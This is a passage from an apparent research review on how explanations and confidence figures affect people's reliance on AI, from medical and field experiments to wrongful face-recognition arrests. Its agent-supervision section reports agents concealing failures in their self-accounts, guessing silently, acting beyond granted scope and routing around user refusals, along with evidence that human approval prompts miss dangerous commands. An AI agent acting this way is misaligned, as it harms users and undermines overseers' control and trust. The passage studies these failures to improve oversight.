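| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Compared with the basic version, they raised the share of correct decisions by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They still improved decisions overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. With effects of this size, they produce more correct decisions than the basic version whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 95% of the time, 1,000 written explanations would lead to about 46 more correct decisions when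 the AI was right and about 3 more mistakes when it was wrong.

Whether that is a good trade depends on the kinds of mistakes involved, since missing a melanoma is far worse than sending someone with a harmless mole to a doctor. Most of the AI's benefit was on harmless moles, where accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Accuracy across all photographs rose by 6.1 points, which implies a gain of only about 1 point on melanomas.

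GPT-4V wrote its explanations to fit predictions that another model had already made. When that model mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation cited the mole's asymmetry. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too, and a lay person can't judge how much is too much. People also gave poor explanations too much credit. When the AI was right, written explanations outperformed heat maps and similar photographs most clearly in cases where dermatologists had rated the explanations as low in quality.

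### Primary care physicians

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph of one of 34 skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses, in order. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and seeing its prediction raised this by 21.5 percentage points.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the AI's prediction and no explanation. Their gain was largest with this basic version, at 25.8 points, and smallest with written explanations, at 17.7 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval ran from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better.

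Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the physicians' expertise. However, a wrong prediction could lower accuracy only when a physician had started with the right diagnosis, and there were few such cases. About 38 physicians received each kind of help, and each saw 2 or 3 wrong predictions, which makes about 95 cases per kind of help. At their average accuracy, the physicians would have started with the right diagnosis in only about 11 of them. In the rest, a physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would score the same as one who ignored the AI.

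The physicians also passed up much good advice. With the AI's help, the first of their three diagnoses was right about 33% of the time, but it would have been right about 79% of the time if they had copied the AI's answer. The share of cases in which any of the three was right rose from 16.1% to about 60%, so many physicians seem to have listed the AI's answer second or third.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that a further 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians did. This is better evidence for the value of expertise than a comparison with lay people doing an easier task. But Xu and colleagues call a person deferential if they were right only on cases the AI also got right. Someone with little skill can meet that definition without following the AI, so part of the gap may reflect the students'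 weaker diagnoses.

Expertise protected physicians less when they saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis. Among those given written explanations, seeing the advice first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points. An explanation can shape a physician's diagnosis if she reads it before making one, whereas she weighs a later explanation against the diagnosis she has already made.

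Written explanations did have one advantage for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). This held even when the AI was wrong, while the other kinds of help made the match worse. A physician who knows when she is likely to be wrong can order a test or ask a colleague, though the experiment allowed neither.

### Radiologists

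In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported a result that seems to favour detailed explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. In their study, 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, for a total of 2,020 assessments. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's response to one of three prompts, which asked it to diagnose the patient, to list and explain possible diagnoses, or to diagnose the patient and explain step by step.

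| GPT-4's output | Average words | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 63 | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 209 | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step by step | 189 | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges cover wrong diagnoses with correct and incorrect explanations. For the ranked list, the table counts only the top diagnosis.)

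Radiologists who saw the step-by-step output were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw the standard output, with a 95% range of 0.3 to 14.2. The paper describes the standard output as a diagnosis without explanation, but at 63 words it often contained reasons. In the printed example, GPT-4 mentions a mass in the patient's eye and further masses in the liver before concluding that she has metastatic cancer. The experiment therefore compared shorter and longer reasons. Because none of the prompts asked for a confidence figure, it didn't test whether one could replace the reasons.

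Spitzer and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. The last column of the table only partly supports this. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasoning than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the standard output.

Some of the advantage came from GPT-4's own accuracy, since it gave the right diagnosis in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 with the standard prompt. Radiologists followed its right diagnoses about nine times in ten, so the extra right diagnosis could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step format still raised the odds of a right diagnosis by about two thirds. But when they kept only the cases where all three outputs were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy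 was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 89.6% with the standard output, and the difference was no longer significant. They point out that this restriction removes the cases where the AI's help mattered most.

The ranked list was about as long as the step-by-step output, so length can't explain why radiologists did better with one than the other. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, arguments for both sides reduced overreliance, but those users saw no verdict, whereas the radiologists' list had a clear favourite at the top. Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that a list of five can look complete and discourage people from considering a sixth possibility.

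### What could explain the difference

The two medical experiments may not conflict. A 2-point improvement in physicians' accuracy from detailed explanations would fall within the 95% ranges of both. The physicians' apparent preference for the basic version could be due to chance, and so could much of the radiologists' gain.

If the difference is real, the AI's error rate is unlikely to be the cause, since both AIs were right roughly four times in five. A more promising cause is whether explaining could change the AI's answer. The explanations left the AI's prediction unchanged in the skin experiment, but asking for reasoning in the radiology experiment could change the diagnosis. A designer who cut that reasoning to save the reader time might therefore also get a worse answer.

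The radiologists could also check more than the physicians could. If GPT-4's output describes masses in the liver, a radiologist can look for them on the scan, and she knows which diseases would cause them. The physicians had only a photograph, and when an explanation mentioned an "irregular border", they had to decide how irregular it was. The eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) suggests that explanations of skin images can still help when they resemble a dermatologist's own.

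Finally, the radiologists were working in their own field, and without AI they were right 77.6% of the time on the cases in the restricted comparison. Family doctors, who were right on one in nine skin photographs, are also professionals, but only the radiologists could usually tell whether a reason was good.

In an older experiment with chest radiographs, Prinster and colleagues (2024) did vary the AI's confidence. They gave 220 physicians, including radiologists, simulated advice that either marked the relevant part of the image or compared the image with a typical example. Marking the image led to more accurate diagnoses when the advice was right, but it also made physicians quicker to accept the advice, right or wrong. The effect on accuracy depended on the combination of the AI's confidence and the physician's expertise, which is a reason to doubt any single rule about how much to explain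 at high confidence. Every physician saw an explanation, so the experiment had no group with minimal explanations.

### Screening proposals for innovations

Experts have less to check when a decision is partly a matter of opinion. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues describe a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. 228 people screened 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity to decide which should advance to the next round. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with its recommendation and a written rationale.

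Some criteria were objective, meaning a screener could settle them by looking at the facts, and others were subjective. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting an entry on subjective grounds, screeners followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. When it recommended rejection on objective grounds, the rationale made no significant difference. Mouse-click records show that screeners who examined these objective rejections more closely were more likely to overrule them, but they may have looked more closely because they already disagreed.

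The rationale affected the 72 experts about as much as the 156 other screeners. This seems to contradict the skin experiment, but "expert" here meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve, such as an employee, sponsor or reviewer. They know the competition well, but that doesn't give them facts to refute a claim that an idea lacks promise.

A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 screening decisions. It reports that people with either kind of AI help made better decisions than people without, but that the rationale brought no improvement over the recommendation alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the newest version, in which only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. Screeners who saw rationales were less likely to overrule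 GPT-4 when it was wrong, so they rejected more entries that an independent panel of experts thought should go through.

The panel's view is the only standard of quality here, and nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. If the screeners, GPT-4 and the panel all rejected an unusual idea, that rejection would count as correct.

### Stocking shops

In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees of a large fashion company who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The company can measure the results of these decisions in sales. In *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade.

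Employees had advice from a simple rule, a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales, for half of the decisions. For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays, and was much harder to understand. Employees accepted the model's advice more often and got better results with it, even though the two algorithms performed similarly. When they overruled the simple rule, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less.

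Suppose a shop sold 5, 10 and then 20 handbags in the last three weeks, and the rule gives these weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending 14. An employee can see that most of the 14 comes from the latest week, decides that week was a fluke, and sends 8. If demand is rising, the shop will run out, which in the decision model is the loss from rejecting correct advice after reading the reasons for it. In interviews, DeStefano and colleagues found that employees often made up stories of this kind and believed they understood the causes of sales better than they did.

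The simple rule, which users could see and dispute, made them less willing to follow advice, while GPT-4's rationales, which contained arguments for the recommendation, made them more willing. Both changed how often people followed the advice without making them better at telling when to follow it.

The fashion experiment cannot isolate the effect of explanation because the algorithms also differed in other ways. Employees knew that respected coworkers had helped develop and test the opaque model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this is partly why employees accepted it. It would be useful to test how employees respond to the same recommendation with and without the reasons for it.

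### Confident errors at work

The two field experiments measured real decisions that affected shops and applicants. Laboratory tasks can't show whether misunderstanding a rule causes a shop to run out of stock. The doctors in the medical experiments had specialist knowledge, but they judged cases on a screen and couldn't examine the patient or order another test, as they normally would to resolve a doubt about the AI's advice.

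The skin experiment came closest to having enough errors for the decisive comparison. Its lay participants made about 310 decisions on wrong predictions with each kind of help, close to the roughly 350 needed in the earlier example. The physicians made about 95 with each kind, and the radiologists roughly 100 to 175. But the main results of these experiments don't separate wrong predictions made with high confidence from other wrong predictions, and the radiologists saw no confidence figure.

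A hospital could collect the missing evidence during its normal work by showing doctors the AI's diagnosis and confidence in every case and deciding at random whether to show the reasons too. Collecting the 7,000 confident cases per group from the earlier example would take 70 days at 200 such cases a day. Finding out which diagnoses were wrong would take much longer, because nobody would have a reason to reopen the cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong answer.

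## Studies of people supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps. A doctor who reads an AI's diagnosis has one answer to judge, but an agent may visit dozens of web pages or change dozens of files before it delivers a result. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time. A user who sees "99% confident" therefore needs to know whether the figure is for one step or the whole task.

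Explanations also take new forms. An action trace, which often includes the agent's reasoning and screenshots, is a very detailed explanation. A summary condenses the trace. A permission prompt is close to a minimal explanation because it describes one action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. It usually doesn't include a confidence figure.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents act faster than people can meaningfully review, and that agents' accounts of their own behaviour can conceal failures. The evidence for an important decision may also be scattered through a long trace. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset, which changes the population the results describe. They tested whether eight AI models could pick out decisions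 that a user should verify. The best models scored only about 0.5 out of 1 on real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done, so users can't yet rely on another AI to tell them which parts of a trace to read.

People may also take a finished-looking result as a sign that the agent is confident. A completed order or a program that passes its tests suggests success even if the agent gives no probability. This is an inference, because the agents in the next two studies reported no confidence figure, but some participants' comments support it.

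### Traces and summaries

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent from Microsoft. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants supervised an agent on three tasks at once and could see its full trace. Participant and agent together failed in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Another participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the pizza order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.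 Nine of the twelve participants complained that the trace was too long or repetitive.

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. Participants judged whether the agent's answer was right and could still open the full trace.

| Display | Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | Correct judgments when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
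| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

(For some tasks, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgment.)

People who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a flowchart that reads "find the child's price, multiply by four" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. In the decision model, a summary like this lowers r, the effort of reading, but also q, the share of errors that reading exposes. The list of assumptions could show directly that the agent had guessed. However, each display came with different tasks, so some of the differences between displays may be due to how hard the tasks were.

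For the third study, the researchers built a display that listed the requirements and assumptions and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 |
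| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | Not given |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when missing one (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

(The counts follow from the reported percentages and averages.)

People caught wrong answers 41 seconds faster on average with the redesigned display. The standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, was about 62 seconds, so the difference was about two thirds of a standard deviation. Hedges' g, which expresses the difference in standard deviations and corrects for small samples, was −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

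People worked faster with the new display but didn't catch more errors. The two extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. People were also more confident with the new display when they missed an error. Because the study had so few participants, the 95% intervals for accuracy and time include the possibility of no effect, and the interval for confidence starts at about zero. Participants could use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

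Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks may have contributed to the extra confidence. The display put one beside every requirement that the agent's trace listed as met, even if the agent hadn't met it. One participant said that the system "doesn't really have a confidence" but seemed "100% confident" because of the check marks.

### Code that passes its checks

Programmers can often run automatic tests, which seem to be a better signal than a check mark. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what happens when the tests miss a defect. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a silent defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. In the remaining two, it had a visible failure, with a comment that exposed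 the problem.

Participants easily identified the visible failures, and they could not move on until the checks passed. They fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. Although the instructions had warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality, one participant said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct".

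Most participants didn't simply accept the code, though. The table shows how far they got in checking the 71 silent defects.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects by other routes.)

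In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. A supervisor who counted tests would give all three the same credit.

Activity is therefore a poor measure of oversight. Typing speed and cursor movement didn't distinguish people who fixed the defect from those who missed it, and gaze and heart measurements weren't reliable guides either. People who fixed the defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent longer on the task, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8.

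Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether their code worked. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. After three tasks, they saw how their solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, but their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

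A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it's only suggestive. If the effect is real, users of a system that is usually right will have plenty of time to become less careful between errors.

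### Permission prompts

A permission prompt appears before the action, when the user can still prevent a mistake. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well prompts limit an agent. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of email and travel tasks. Of the 18 actions the agent attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them.

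One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that exceeded the task. The third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information, choosing whether to allow such actions, forbid them or be asked each time. All groups saw the same plain descriptions of the actions, including any amount or recipient.

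| Action beyond the task | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved when a model reviewed first | Approved when users set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
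| All seven actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column covers only prompts that appeared because the participant had chosen "ask". People who felt strongly enough to forbid an action never saw a prompt for it, which could make the remaining users look more permissive. But this can't account for the whole difference. Counting everything that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the excessive actions still went ahead in this group, compared with 40% and 46% in the others. (The difference from the second group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.)

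The rules had little effect because 114 of the 140 that participants wrote were "ask" rules. These rules sent the decision back to participants as a prompt, which they usually approved. This group still reported a high degree of control, as did the other two groups.

Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake, since a traveller might be glad that the agent called the airport. But some approvals contradicted what participants had said beforehand. In 56 cases, a participant in the rules group was asked to approve an action they had earlier said the agent should "never" take, and they approved it in 24 of those cases. Nothing in the simulation affected participants' real money or messages, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. Because every group saw the same descriptions, the experiment can't show whether more detailed ones would have helped.

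Professionals describe similar habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Many of these questions allowed more than one answer.

| How they handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
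| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |

People may overstate how carefully they read, but it is sensible to vary how much they check. In the decision model, this means reading more when L, the loss from an error, is high. But a prompt may not show which requests are dangerous. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another refused several requests, but the agent continued by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

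More detail doesn't necessarily solve this. In the survey, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skipped or cut short their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Still, 57.9% wanted a permanent record of the agent's activity, which can be useful after something goes wrong even if nobody read it beforehand.

Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 20 times may trust the agent, but may also be tired or in a hurry. A system that learned from those clicks to stop requesting approval could permanently allow actions that the person approved without paying attention.

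### What approval records leave out

Companies that develop AI agents have records of far more user decisions than any experiment could collect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts bypassed.

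The overall approval rate doesn't show whether the approvals were right. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts might be stopping every dangerous command or none of them. The same problem arose with the three users who each agreed with 80 of the scout's verdicts.

Anthropic also ran an experiment that tests this. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

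The company was arguing for that automated check, which it was making the default on several paid plans. The testers also had none of their own projects at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than ordinary users. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked every command would score 100%. Even so, the experiment gives good reason to doubt that a short prompt will stop a dangerous action when nearly all earlier prompts were routine.

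Experienced users seem to rely less on approval prompts and more on watching the agent. According to Anthropic figures reported by Blockchain News, new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who have reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interruptions are hard to interpret, however, because one could correct an error, add a forgotten instruction or stop work that was going well. The rise in automatic approval is equally ambiguous. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's own text, points out that the agent asks for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may come from users changing a setting to suit a preference they already had.

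Anthropic's closest measure of real outcomes comes from sessions its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model judged that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. The sessions weren't a random sample, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

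## Inquiries into errors that operators accepted

When a user accepts a system's error that kills someone or jails the wrong person, an inquiry or lawsuit may later establish what the system reported and what the user could have checked. Two kinds of case are unusually well documented: a missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft, and American police arresting people because of face-recognition matches.

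### The Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile hit a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them as friendly or hostile. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery's crew. The inquiry summary mentions no confidence figure accompanying the symbol.

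The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer an automatic IFF (identification friend or foe) radio query. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet coming in to land also fit them. The investigators thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

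The crew had about a minute to decide, and few ways to check:

- They could query the aircraft, and did, but got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- They could not use a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft carried, because the battery did not have the codes loaded. (A complete power failure might have silenced that one too.)
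- They had a poor view of what else was in the sky. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- They could wait. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Waiting was cheap only if the symbol was wrong. If it was right, the verification cost could have been the crew's own lives.

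The Ministry of Defence reports that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that this crew had practised on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The crew had followed its rules of engagement, but the inquiry listed those rules among the contributory factors, along with the training, the classification criteria, and the missing codes and equipment.

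The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, similarly described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, with operators "trained to trust the system's software". That protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights.

They engaged all nine missiles and also fired at two friendly aircraft. They attacked only about one in 20,000 friendly flights, but two of their 11 targets, or 18%, were friendly. The second figure is closer to what a crew needs to know when a missile symbol appears. The error rate for the symbol this crew saw may have been even higher, since the board mentions no attack by a real anti-radiation missile in its summary. For an identical radar track, a calibrated confidence figure would have to be lower in a sky full of friendly aircraft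 than in a mass missile attack.

The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also recommended better IFF and information sharing between air-defence systems. This crew would have needed those improvements too, because permission to overrule a symbol would have been of limited use to them without other information to compare it with.

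### Face-recognition matches

A face-recognition system turns a photograph into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of faces in a database, and returns a list of the most similar ones, often with scores. A score of 93% measures how alike two codes are. It does not mean a 93% chance that they belong to the same person, as the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains in a Florida lawsuit. (The ACLU, or American Civil Liberties Union, is a civil rights group.)

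The chance that a match is correct can be much lower than its similarity score. One Florida database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If just one innocent face in a million scored 93% or more against a blurry still, a search would find about 38 of them. Even if the culprit were also on the list, a person picked from it at random would have less than a 3% chance of being him.

The lawsuit concerns Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. He lived more than 300 miles away and says he had never been there. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The complaint gives only his side, but it describes the investigation in detail.

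Police had a phone photograph of a screen showing the restaurant's security footage. A sheriff's sergeant ran a search and, according to the investigating officer's notes, reported that Dillon was "a 93% match on facial features". The complaint alleges that the sergeant did not pass on how many other candidates there were, how they scored or how poor the image was.

The officer applied for a warrant more than seven months later. By then, the restaurant's manager had told him that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon had denied everything and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the incident. The complaint alleges that the application left all of this out but repeated the 93%. It also alleges that police never requested the restaurant's mobile-order records or showed the child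 any photographs.

The officer did seek confirmation from a lineup of six photographs, and the manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. But the software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, and police usually choose the other faces in a lineup to resemble their candidate. Dillon would probably have been the best likeness whether or not he was guilty, so the manager's choice largely repeated the software's evidence. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from such lineups in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests. The missing IFF reply could mislead a Patriot crew in the same way, since the system had already used it to classify the aircraft.

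Casino guards in Reno detained Jason Killinger in 2023 after software matched him to a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. *Complaint*, by Killinger's lawyer (Keyser-Cooper, 2025), quotes the body-camera recording of the police officer who arrived. The guards told the officer that the match was 100%. The officer had Killinger's driving licence, and records checks showed that both it and the banned man's licence were valid. He then guessed that the two men were the same person, with a contact at the licensing department, and arrested Killinger. Fingerprints cleared Killinger at the jail.

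Taken literally, a report of 100% confidence leads to this kind of guess, because no evidence can lower the probability and the user has to find another explanation for a valid licence in another name. Suppose such a licence is 1,000 times as likely if the match is wrong as if it is right. At 99% confidence, the licence would reduce the odds in favour of the match from 99:1 to about 1:10, a probability of 9%.

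The officer made the arrest both because of the figure and because he thought the photographs showed the same man. In January 2026 he testified that such an arrest needed corroboration and that he had had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found that 15 of the 23 police departments with sufficiently detailed records had arrested people without any independent evidence after facial recognition software identified them, in most cases against the departments' own policies. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". Another described the software as having "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

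People can describe a software match with more certainty as they pass it on. In a memo quoted by the ACLU (2026), a bank investigator told police that software had "suggested" Kimberlee Williams as a suspect. In his next sentence, he called the result of comparing photographs an "identification". In a 2015 Jacksonville case described in the Dillon complaint, the software's confidence was low, but an analyst told officers that the man it matched was the likely culprit. The man maintained that the match was false. A designer who calibrates the confidence score cannot control how people later describe the result.

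Officers also accepted matches that may have come without a score. In St Louis, a detective searched with a blurry image of an attacker in a hood and surgical mask, and the software returned several matches. The Washington Post's account of the case includes no score. The city's policy called such results "nonscientific". The victim, who had a brain injury and remembered very little, first pointed to a different man in the lineup, but police steered him to Christopher Gatlin. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release.

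A detailed explanation might not have prevented these arrests. An image examiner in Michigan wrongly picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of candidates and later gave many reasons for her choice, including the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips. A man who looks like the suspect shares such features with him, so listing them exposes few errors.

Facial recognition software correctly identified Jason Vernau as the man in the bank's video, but the bank had sent police footage of the wrong customer. No explanation of the match could have revealed this mistake, but the time stamp on Vernau's transaction would have.

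### Separating the causes

| Possible cause | Tornado | Dillon (alleged) | Killinger (alleged) | Gatlin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stated certainty | A missile symbol; no figure mentioned | "93% match" | "100% match" | No score mentioned |
| Missing reasons | Inquiry does not list this as a factor | No other candidates or image quality given | Guards cited the software and the resemblance | A list of similar faces |
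| Time pressure | About one minute | None; over seven months | No deadline, though he was in handcuffs | None; eight months before the lineup |
| Poor training | Taught to trust the system | Little or none on the software's limits | No department policy; training came later | Policy warned against relying on a match |
| No independent evidence | No view of the wider airspace | Evidence against the match ignored | Valid licence explained away | None beyond the lineup |

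Time pressure is a plausible cause only of the Tornado shootdown, where the Patriot crew had a minute and almost no means of checking. The police had months in two of the other cases and could have made a phone call or looked in a wallet in the third, so a faster explanation would not have helped them.

The Patriot crew apparently saw no confidence figure and still accepted the error, so high reported confidence was not necessary for people to accept it. It may still have contributed to the arrests of Dillon and Killinger, since people in the city-photo experiment accepted more errors when the reported confidence was inflated. This can't be tested in Dillon's case, because nobody can rerun the investigation without the 93% figure.

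The effect of the missing reasons is the hardest to judge. If the sergeant had sent Dillon's photograph with ten others that scored 92%, the officer might have hesitated. Showing these alternatives would have been a more useful form of detailed explanation than adding detail about Dillon's own face.

### What courts and police have changed

Detroit now has some of the strictest rules on police use of facial recognition. The city settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024 and agreed that police would not arrest anyone based solely on a match, or on a match followed by a lineup. According to Biometric Update, police also need independent evidence before holding such a lineup, and officers must be trained. Fortune (2024) reports that police agreed to review cases from 2017 to 2023 and notify a prosecutor of any arrest made without independent evidence.

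The rule about lineups matters because a policy that only calls a match a "lead" is easy to satisfy. Jacksonville Beach had such a policy. It told officers to rely on the agency's own determination of identity but did not define what that required, so an officer could easily think a lineup was enough.

Courts have disagreed about whether officers are personally liable. In the Reno case, the judge gave the officer qualified immunity for the arrest but let Killinger add the city as a defendant, according to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino Arrest*. Qualified immunity protects officials unless they break clearly established law. In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused a detective the same protection at an early stage of a lawsuit. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated conclusion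 by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

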